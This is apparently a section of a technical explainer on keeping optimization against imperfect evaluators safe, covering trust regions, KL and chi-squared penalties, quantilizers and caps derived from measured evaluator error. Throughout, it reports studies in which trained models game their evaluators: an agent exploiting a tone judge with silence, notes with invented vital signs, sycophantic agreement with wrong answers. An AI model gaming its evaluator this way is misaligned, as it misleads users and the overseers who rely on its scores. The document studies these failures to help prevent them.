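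The theorem shows that a safe optimization strength exists for some proxy. It doesn't identify that strength or guarantee that one exists for the proxy a developer has. Designers can't build the proxy used in the proof, because it combines independent noise with the true objective, which they don't have. Unlike independent noise, real evaluators' errors follow patterns, such as favoring long answers. The theorem also sets no minimum on the gain, which may be negligible if the proxy contains very little information about the true objective.

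The calculation behind the proof shows that, for any evaluator, a little optimization helps if ordinary outputs with higher scores tend to be better. As optimization starts, the true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy score and true value across the default behaviour. In the five-output example, the covariance is positive for evaluator A and negative for evaluator B, which is why B supports no optimization. People could estimate the covariance by having a better evaluator grade a sample of ordinary outputs, which are usually the easiest to judge. A positive result would justify a first step away from the default but would not show how many more steps are safe.

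## Staying close to familiar behaviour with trust regions and KL penalties

Even when a first step away from the default behaviour helps, someone has to decide how much further to go. In numerical optimization, the standard procedure for this is the trust region. Methods for training language models borrow from it, but they replace the one measurement that makes the original procedure safe.

### The classical trust region

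A trust region is the neighbourhood of the current position in which a simplified model of the objective is accurate enough to act on. Chen (2025), in *Lecture 24*, sets out the algorithm for minimizing a function, and it works the same way for maximizing one:

1. Build a simple model of the objective around the current position, usually from its slope and curvature there.
2. Find the point that the model rates best within a given radius.
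3. Evaluate the real objective at that point, and divide the actual improvement by the improvement the model predicted.
4. If the ratio is below 1/4, cut the radius to a quarter. If it is above 3/4 and the step reached the edge of the region, double the radius, up to a fixed maximum. Otherwise keep the radius as it is.

The algorithm moves to the new point only if the ratio exceeds a small acceptance threshold.

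Suppose that the quality of a report depends on a single setting x, and that the quality is 4x − x³. At x = 0 the slope is 4 and the curvature is zero, so the model predicts a quality of 4x. With a radius of 2, the algorithm tries x = 2, where the model predicts an improvement of 8. The actual quality is 8 − 8 = 0, so the ratio of actual to predicted improvement is zero. The algorithm stays at x = 0 and cuts the radius to 0.5. It then tries x = 0.5, where the predicted improvement is 2 and the actual improvement is 1.875. The ratio is 0.94, so the algorithm moves there and doubles the radius to 1. With a new model built at x = 0.5, it next tries x = 1.5, where the predicted improvement is 1.75 and the actual improvement is 0.75. The ratio of 0.43 is high enough to accept the step but not to enlarge the radius.

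All of this relies on evaluating the real objective at each new point, which nobody can do when the top evaluator is missing. Suppose the best available evaluator overlooks the cubic term and scores every report at 4x. If developers use its scores as the "actual improvement", the ratio is 1 at every step and the radius keeps doubling. Starting from x = 0 with a radius of 2, the algorithm moves to x = 2 and then to x = 6, where the true quality is −192. The ratio compares the local model with the evaluator, so it can reveal errors in the model but not in the evaluator. Developers can instead fix the radius in advance, but they must choose it without the feedback that made the method adaptive.

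### How TRPO and PPO limit each update

Reinforcement learning needs a trust region even when the evaluator is perfect. The system acts according to its current policy, which is the set of probabilities it gives to its possible actions. The training algorithm uses the results to estimate how a slightly different policy would score. This estimate becomes less accurate as the two policies diverge, because the new policy reaches situations that the current one rarely reaches.

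Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, turned this into an algorithm known as TRPO. It rests on a bound that *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates:

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · KL(old, new)

J is the policy's real average score, L is the estimate made with the old policy's data, C is a constant, and the KL divergence is the largest across all situations. A new policy that maximizes the right-hand side can't score worse than the old one. In practice, TRPO maximizes L while keeping the average KL divergence below a limit δ. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the algorithm approximates L by a straight line and the KL divergence by a quadratic, moves to the best point under those approximations, and then shortens the step if necessary until it satisfies the limit. Schulman and colleagues found that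 this usually gives steady improvement with little tuning, although the approximations depart from the theory.

This guarantee applies to the proxy score. TRPO protects against errors in the estimate L, but if the proxy score rewards overconfident reports, the guarantee implies that the model will steadily become more overconfident.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a simpler method, PPO. For each action the system has tried, PPO divides the action's new probability by its old one and removes any incentive to push this ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, if an action had a probability of 10% and turned out better than expected, training gains nothing from raising its probability above 12%. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that this technique, called clipping, does not define a formal trust region. An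 update aimed at other actions can still push an action's ratio outside the range.

Both methods measure change from the latest policy, so the trust region moves with the system. Suppose a system produces a bad output one time in a million, and the evaluator overrates it. If each update raises the output's probability by a fifth, which PPO permits with ε = 0.2, 72 updates bring it to one half. No single update moves the policy by more than 0.015 nats, and the 72 divergences sum to less than 0.1 nats. But the final policy is 6.2 nats from the original one, because KL divergences along a path don't add up to the divergence between its ends. Developers who monitored only the size of each update would have no warning.

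### The KL penalty and its solution

To control the total departure, developers can measure it from a fixed reference policy. This is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model supplies the proxy score. In the form that Wang and colleagues give in their survey of reward hacking, training maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference policy, π is the optimized policy, r(y) is the proxy score of an output y, and β is the penalty per nat of KL divergence from π₀. Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law concerns the same trade-off, with λ equal to 1/β.

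The best policy has a simple form. Let π*(y) be π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for r(y), the objective becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the last part depends on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. The maximum is therefore at π = π*, or

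π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Training multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the report-writing assistant can produce a plain report, a careful one or an overconfident one, and the evaluator overrates the overconfident one:

| | Proxy score | True score | Reference policy | β = 2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 0 | 0 | 70% | 57% | 10% |
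| Careful report | 1 | 1 | 29% | 39% | 31% |
| Overconfident report | 3 | −2 | 1% | 4% | 59% |
| Average proxy score | | | 0.32 | 0.50 | 2.07 |
| Average true score | | | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.86 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | | 0 | 0.05 | 2.21 |

With β = 2, the overconfident report becomes 4.5 times as likely relative to the plain one, but the assistant still improves because it writes careful reports more often. With β = 0.5, the factor is 403 and the overconfident report dominates. Lowering β therefore produces the same rise-and-fall curve as before.

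The KL penalty discourages departure from familiar behaviour but does not set a limit on it. Doubling every proxy score has the same effect on the solution as halving the penalty coefficient β, so a value of β that worked with one reward model may allow far too much departure with another. *Catastrophic Goodhart* mentions a common remedy, adjusting β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, but developers still have to choose the target.

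### Whether a small KL divergence means safety

A limit on KL divergence guarantees that outputs the reference policy never produces stay impossible, because any policy that produced one would have an infinite KL divergence from the reference. The limit gives weaker protection against outputs that are merely rare. An output with an original probability of one in a million can reach about 1.2% within a budget of 0.1 nats, and 9.5% within a budget of 1 nat. That may be tolerable for a clumsy sentence but not for an action that shuts down a power grid.

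A rare output can also have an enormous effect on the average score. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, treats the proxy score as the sum of true utility and an error, and examines what happens if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Take all outputs that score above some high threshold t, and raise their combined probability to c/t. They now contribute at least c to the average score. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

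(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(score > t)]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. The following table gives the cost for c = 5, first for a heavy tail and then for an exponential one:

| Threshold t | Cost in nats if P(score > t) = 1/t³ | Cost in nats if P(score > t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 5.0 |
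| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 5.0 |

When the error in the proxy score has a heavy tail, a system can raise its average score by 5 points with very little KL divergence from the reference policy by producing an extremely overrated output on very rare occasions. Its real quality does not improve. If true utility has a light tail, a policy with nearly zero KL divergence from the reference policy must have nearly the same average utility, however high its proxy score.

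The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, it is more likely that under a small fixed β, both the score and the KL divergence grow very large, and true utility may then grow too. The paper argues informally that a hard cap on KL divergence may be worse. Suppose the system can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the evaluator, and how extreme the exploits are. To raise its score under the cap, it makes the exploits more extreme and offsets the added divergence by exploiting less often or letting ordinary quality slip back. Once most of the score comes from exploits, letting quality slip lowers the score less than exploiting less often does, for the same reduction in divergence. With a heavy-tailed evaluator, a hard cap may therefore lose even the system's early improvement.

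This failure does not occur when the proxy score is bounded or light-tailed. Developers can impose a bound by clipping the scores, but this introduces a different error if the real stakes are extreme. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to consider how far a gain or loss exceeds the limit.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* finds that loosening the penalty keeps raising true utility when tails are light, utility and error are independent, and utility has no upper limit. An earlier forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explains the intuition. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values beyond four standard deviations are also beyond five. Because extreme values are so rare, a very high score most likely combines moderate amounts of utility and error, so stronger selection raises utility. With heavy tails, one huge value is more likely than two moderate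 ones. If error has the heavier tail, the huge value is nearly always error.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear to produce light-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, and used one of them to score 16,000 sequences from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, apart from one ambiguous case on random text. They also searched directly for sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats, and would have raised average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find more extreme cases, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

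If the tails are light, though, the favourable theorem seems to predict no overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues observed it repeatedly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes the discrepancy mainly to the theorem's assumption that errors are independent of quality. Suppose an evaluator judges very good and very bad outputs perfectly, and makes large errors only on middling ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the extreme scores go to middling outputs. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* expects dependence in practice, because more ambitious plans vary more in quality and are harder to evaluate. Formal proofs are an exception, since a program can check even a very good one. Without independence, selection can do worse on average than a random choice, even if the evaluator is unbiased, which cannot happen with independent errors.

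Light tails rule out one cause of overoptimization, but the ordinary causes remain. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### When the reference policy is itself a guess

The effect of a KL penalty also depends on the reference policy. For a language model, this is usually a network trained to predict human text. Developers would like the system to stay close to human behaviour, but they only have the network's predictions of it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much can go wrong when the two differ.

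Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because the training data was too limited to rule it out. By the measure that training minimizes, the imitator is only 0.01 nats from people. A system that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator, but its KL divergence from people is infinite because it takes the action 1% of the time and people never do.

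An optimizer can seek out these leftover probabilities. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealized imitator called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and favours those with short programs. For each hypothesis that fits the record, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, then predicts behaviour that maximizes the system's reward. Past data can't distinguish the two. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second program is only slightly longer, which limits how much less weight the imitator gives it. If it is 20 bits longer, for instance, it keeps about a millionth of the first program's weight. The system can then wait for the event and switch to maximizing its reward with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however long it continues, even if no human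 would ever behave that way.

More data hardly helps. As the record gets longer, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complicated, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real imitator, the language model Mixtral-8x7B. It served as the reference policy and played a student in a simulated conversation. An agent playing the teacher received a reward when a separate model judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. They first tried a fixed penalty per token (a word or part of a word), but the penalty stopped affecting the agent's behaviour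 once it had found a high-scoring strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built an agent that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to stay silent, and the student stayed silent too. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing it added little to the KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent adopted the same strategy with moderate success. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to their students with repeated silence even once in 22,000 conversations, the rarity that corresponds to 10 nats. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it rated the unoptimized model's above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time, and above the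 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

This was a small experiment, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. It also leaves part of the theory untested, because the theorem relies on reward-maximizing strategies being simple in general, and the silent strategy is simple for other reasons. The practical lesson about budgets is better supported. When the researchers lengthened the conversation and kept the total budget fixed, the share of empty replies stayed about the same or increased, even though the average divergence per token fell. Developers who track the average per token can therefore miss a permanent change in behaviour that uses the divergence budget only once, at the start.

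A contributor to *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, has a similar intuition that the penalty mostly works sentence by sentence in current models. It would prevent gibberish, but a model could still write natural paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. With high probability, a system that stays within some KL budget of this imitator also stays within that budget of the people it imitates. Where the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities sum to less than one, and the system uses the remainder to ask a human for help, which in theory it does less and less often. They had no practical way to compute this imitator, and they hesitate to recommend an ensemble of models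 as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible. They also accept that staying this close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

### A stricter measure of distance

Some alternatives to KL divergence are worse. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. If this distance is capped at 1%, a system can shift a full 1% of probability to its highest-scoring behaviour, however unlikely that behaviour was before. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a cap, only actions that maximize the proxy score become more likely, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

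The chi-squared divergence is stricter. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. Raising a one-in-a-million output to 9.5% costs 1 nat of KL divergence, but about 9,000 units of chi-squared. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that a chi-squared penalty can guarantee a real improvement. Let P be the gain in proxy score over the reference policy and G the gain in true score, each in units of that score's standard deviation under the reference policy. Let r be the correlation between the two scores, also under the reference policy. If r is positive, then

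G ≥ [P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r

This follows from writing the proxy score as r times the true score plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true score and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a shift of χ² can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore raise the average proxy score by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ², and any further gain must come from the true score.

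For example, if r = 0.8, χ² = 1, and the proxy score has risen by 0.8 standard deviations, the true score must have risen by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If r were only 0.5, the bound would be negative and wouldn't guarantee any improvement. The same inequality blocks the trick in *Catastrophic Goodhart* as long as the proxy score has a finite variance. In the heavy-tailed example, adding 5 points with a threshold of 1,000 requires only 0.07 nats of KL divergence but about 25,000 units of chi-squared, and higher thresholds require even more chi-squared.

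This bound is unusually helpful for developers who lack a stronger evaluator for the optimized system's outputs. They can measure P and χ² directly and need true scores only to estimate r. A sample of ordinary outputs is enough for that, as with the covariance in the previous section, but the estimate can be far off if the sample misses rare outputs. Suppose the true score normally has a standard deviation of 1, and one output in a million has a true score of −1,000 that the evaluator fails to detect. These rare outputs double the variance of the true score and lower a correlation of 0.8 to about 0.57, yet a sample of ten thousand outputs would almost certainly include none of them. Graders who share the evaluator's blind spots can also make r look too high.

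Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty so that it compares how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, which they call its occupancy measure. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in a given situation, but small changes in action can lead to very different situations later. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy caused glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response, but they can differ greatly for an agent that acts over many steps.

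They tested these penalties in five settings, each with a gold evaluator. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles and the true score depended on commuting time. Without a penalty, the autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely. In the insulin simulation, the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot could stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. The table gives median true scores over five runs, and higher is better:

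| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

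Optimization without a penalty did worse than no optimization in every setting. The usual KL penalty prevented the collapse but brought no real improvement in the pandemic and insulin simulations. In the insulin simulation, nearly all of the gain came from comparing occupancy, and switching to chi-squared added little. For the language model, the difference between the penalties was smaller than the variation between runs. A version that compared only situations, not actions, did slightly better in the pandemic simulation with KL divergence than with chi-squared, so the stricter chi-squared measure is not always better.

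Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty sizes and reported the one with the best true score. The table therefore shows what each penalty can achieve when a gold evaluator is available to tune it. Their theory recommends a size of σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy score, but calculating it again requires r. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of sizes, which makes a wrong guess less harmful. For the language model, they did not report a policy trained directly on the gold score as a benchmark, because they found that enough optimization could exploit the gold evaluator too.

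### Whether training for reasoning keeps the penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive model. It is less clear that this holds for models trained to reason. The evaluator for these models is often a program that checks a final answer or runs tests, and developers who trust the program have less reason to keep the model close to the reference policy. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that this trust can be misplaced, because a program that checks only the answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

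A training method can include a KL term without keeping the policy close to the original reference policy. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), a method for training on tasks with checkable answers, limits the average KL divergence between each policy and the one before it. Like TRPO, it controls the size of each update, and developers could add a separate penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

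Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, studied image generators trained with a form of reinforcement learning that compares several images for the same prompt and clips its updates as PPO does. They note that a KL penalty reduces drift from the reference policy but can slow improvement in both the proxy score and real quality, which is why developers might want to leave it out. Clipping was a poor substitute because, given how these models compute probabilities, the ratio of new to old probability averaged less than 1, and highly rated images rarely reached the upper clipping limit. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. Language models compute probabilities differently and may not have this problem. After the researchers rescaled the ratios and evened out the size of updates across the steps of image generation, the gold score stayed stable at a similar proxy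 score, and training was about as fast as without a KL penalty. The corrected clipping still measures each update from the previous policy, so it doesn't limit how far the model can move in total over a long training run.

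## Quantilizers and a cap set by measured error

A KL budget lets a system make a rare output common, because the budget applies to an average over all the system's outputs. A quantilizer limits how much more likely each output can become. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, introduced the design in *Quantilizers* (2016).

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action and has the same role as the reference policy in earlier sections. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, suggests weighting each action by how likely a person is to take it. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that make up a fraction q of the total probability, and draws one of them in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates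 the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer.

The report-writing assistant could act as a 0.1-quantilizer by writing 1,000 drafts and submitting one of the best 100 at random. In an example from MIRI, an AI meant to reduce cancer could do so by spreading another fatal disease. This plan might earn a high proxy score, but people would hardly ever choose it, so a quantilizer would rarely choose it either.

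### The cost bound

Let γ(a) be the base probability of an action a. The quantilizer either drops the action or raises its probability to γ(a)/q, apart from an action on the boundary, which gets something in between. No action ever becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(a), which the evaluator may miss completely but which is never negative. Then

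E[c] under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × E[c] under the base distribution

This holds even if nobody knows the costs. The KL divergence is log(1/q), because each action the quantilizer can still take is 1/q times as likely as before.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which causes a disaster that costs 1,000 units, and the evaluator ranks that plan first:

| q | Plans kept | Chance of disaster | Expected cost | KL divergence (nats) |
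|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 100 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% | 1,000 | 6.9 |

This is the worst case, where the expected harm equals the bound. If the evaluator ranks the disastrous plan 50th instead, the chance of disaster is 1% at q = 0.1 and zero at the two smaller values. Stronger optimization can therefore be safer, but developers can't rely on that unless they know where the bad plans rank.

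A quantilizer limits how much any output's probability can rise, and this limit is much stricter than a KL budget of the same size. A KL budget of 1 nat can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to 9.5%, whereas a quantilizer that uses 1 nat has q = 0.37 and can raise it to at most 2.7 in a million.

Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher proxy score under the same guarantee. If a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely, the guarantee fails whenever all the cost lies in that action. A policy that keeps the guarantee must therefore stay within this limit for every action, and it scores highest by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows and the others none. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this the important part of the work, since it means that someone who can specify a safe policy, but knows nothing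 about the costs except that they are never negative, might as well quantilize.

Best-of-n selection satisfies the same bound with q = 1/n, since an output is at most n times as likely to appear among n drafts as in a single one. But its average proxy score is lower than a quantilizer's under the same bound. If proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten drafts averages 0.91, while a 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.95. Drawing at random from the top k of N drafts also satisfies the bound, with q = k/N. Anyone can build a quantilizer for a language model this way at moderate values of q, although the LessWrong reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A q of one in a million would require at least a million drafts per answer.

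### When hidden effects can be good as well as bad

The bound assumes that hidden effects only do harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without that assumption. Suppose half of the plans in the base distribution have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half have a hidden harm of 100. The hidden effects average zero, so imitating the base distribution is harmless on average. But if the harmful plans are the ones with the higher proxy scores, a 0.5-quantilizer loses 100 every time.

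Carey proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when hidden benefits have an upper limit and hidden harms do not. If only the harms have a limit, the best guarantee comes from either full optimization or plain imitation. If neither has a limit, only imitation gives any guarantee. Real-world actions with large consequences may well belong to this last case.

Carey also ran an early test in three simulated tasks. In the first, a car was supposed to reach a finish line quickly, but the reward at each moment depended on how far right it was, and the maximizer stayed on a hill instead of finishing. The second rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations and earned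 more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks. However, they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping robot task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game. A quantilizer that learns from the top 1% of demonstrations discards 99% of its training data, which may explain part of the result.

### Setting q from the evaluator's error

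The cost bound doesn't indicate which q to use. Jeremy Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, points out that people know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. Gillen proposes deriving q from the evaluator's measured reliability, so that a better evaluator permits stronger optimization.

Taylor had already proved a simpler version, which Gillen discovered only after working out the idea independently. Suppose the proxy score differs from the true score by at most k on average under the base distribution. Treating this gap as the cost, we get an average gap of at most k/q under a q-quantilizer. If proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q has an average proxy score of 1 − q/2, so

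average true score ≥ 1 − q/2 − k/q

The right-hand side is highest at q = √(2k), where it equals 1 − √(2k).

| Average error k | Best q | KL divergence (nats) | Guaranteed true score | Guarantee from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

This limit on optimization strength is a cap in the full sense because it is calculated from the evaluator's competence. It rises slowly as the evaluator improves, since developers must make the average error a hundred times smaller to make q ten times smaller. The calculation gives the q with the best guarantee, which may not give the best actual result. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* uses "hacking threshold" for the point where further optimization starts to lower the true score, and the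 calculated cap can be above or below that point.

A limit on the number of errors can replace a limit on their average size. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues study an agent that looks for situations where its observed reward is above a threshold and picks one at random. If it finds 100 such situations and at most five have a corrupted reward, their average true reward is at least 95% of the threshold.

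In Gillen's own version, the evaluator can express its uncertainty by giving a probability distribution φ over the true value of each policy, instead of a single score. A policy is a complete plan of behaviour. The method has three steps.

**Measuring error under ordinary behaviour.** Developers take ordinary policies held out of the evaluator's training and check how much probability density φ gave to each policy's correct value. The loss is the negative logarithm of that density. From these held-out cases they calculate a bound B on the average loss, with a margin for an unlucky sample. Bounds from theory alone tend to be loose. Gillen cites one that put the error of a handwritten-digit classifier below about 16%, when the actual error was around 1.8%.

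**Loosen the bound as q shrinks.** The cost bound requires costs that are never negative, but a log loss can be negative. Let C be the highest log density that φ gives to any value. (The post's formula for C has the wrong sign.) Adding C to the loss makes it non-negative, and for an optimized policy distribution p the cost bound then gives

E[−log φ(true value)] under p + C ≤ (B + C)/q

For policy distributions other than quantilizers, 1/q is the largest factor by which p raises the probability of any policy. Suppose B + C = 0.2, so that under ordinary behaviour the correct value typically receives at least 82% of the highest density. At q = 0.1 the limit rises to 2, which corresponds to 14% of the highest density. At q = 0.01 the limit is 20, which corresponds to about two billionths of the highest density, so the evaluator's record rules out almost nothing.

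This rule chooses the p whose worst case is best, where the worst case for each p is taken over all assignments of true values that satisfy the loosened bound. Stronger optimization reaches policies with higher estimated value, but it also enlarges the set of true values that the system has to guard against, and at some point the second effect outweighs the first.

The solution is often an ordinary quantilizer, but sometimes it also leaves out the very top of the ranking, where the evaluator's estimates are too noisy. An answer to *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* explains that this happens when the assumed accuracy of the proxy worsens faster than Taylor's bound allows. Gillen solved only small artificial examples and had no fast way to do the calculation for a language model.

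A commenter on Gillen's post observed that almost any method of restraining an optimizer, including a KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem. The choice between methods then depends on which assumption about the evaluator's errors is realistic. Gillen agreed, but said the post's approach has the advantage that people can measure the bound instead of guessing it.

Later theory broadly supports the argument. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure a reward model's error by ε, the square root of its average squared error on the base policy's outputs. They combine ε with a coverage number, the average factor by which a policy raises the probability of the outputs it produces, which is 1/q for a q-quantilizer. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the reward model's average error on the quantilizer's outputs to ε/√q. With ε = 0.05 and q =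 0.01, the limit is 0.5. If 0.05 were instead the average absolute error, the guaranteed limit would be only 5.

Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection method can remove the problem. For any method and any C of at least 16, there are cases where the reward model has error ε and the method falls short of some policy with coverage number C or less by at least ε√C/4. With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, the shortfall is at least 0.125. Developers can reduce it with a more accurate evaluator, or with a base policy that produces good outputs more often. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n selection rose and then fell as n increased, while accuracy under a method with a built-in chi-squared limit levelled off.

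### What held-out cases can miss

All of these bounds depend on the average error under ordinary behaviour, which developers estimate from a sample and may get wrong. If they check 1,000 ordinary outputs and find no serious failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A 0.1-quantilizer could raise a 0.3% rate to 3%, and a 0.01-quantilizer could raise it to 30%. Below q = 0.003, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the failure rate. Strong optimization with a low risk therefore requires checking a very large number of ordinary outputs without finding a serious failure.

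Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, show that it matters a great deal where developers look. In their setting, experts grade a small number of outputs, developers use the grades to correct an automated judge, and then they train a model against the corrected judge. The resulting shortfall, compared with training on the true reward, is at most

(λ/2) × coverage × remaining error

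Here λ is the optimization strength, the inverse of the penalty per nat. The remaining error is the variance of the corrected judge's mistakes on the kind of outputs the experts graded. Coverage is the largest ratio between how often an optimized model might produce an output and how often that output appears among the graded ones. If experts grade only ordinary outputs, coverage can be huge.

The remedy is envelope sampling, in which developers first obtain a model optimized against the uncorrected judge, then have experts grade its outputs, with extra weight on the rarer ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on a model that writes clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. A stronger language model served as the gold evaluator. When the eight graded notes came from the model's ordinary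 behaviour, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%, and quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When the eight notes came from envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0% and quality rose slightly, to 0.658.

In the second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after the user had endorsed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was originally wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 envelope samples brought it down to 2.1%. Seeing every possible answer at least once took about 450 envelope samples, compared with more than 14,000 ordinary ones.

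This is a serious problem for a cap based on held-out ordinary cases, and a useful remedy for developers whose only difficulty with their best evaluator is its expense. But the remedy requires a stronger evaluator to grade the samples, and the theory assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, which Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge people typically cannot verify.

The first open problem Gillen lists is the deeper limitation: "Training data is fundamentally limited to outcomes that humans can evaluate". The formulas refer to the true value of a policy, but the held-out cases contain human grades. If the reviewer who knows little statistics grades both the training cases and the held-out ones, an evaluator that has learned to imitate the reviewer will show a very small error, and the method will permit strong optimization. The cap then protects against differences between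 the evaluator and the reviewer, but the assistant can still exploit everything the reviewer overlooks. Measured error can only set a cap relative to whoever does the measuring, so it does not supply the missing top evaluator.

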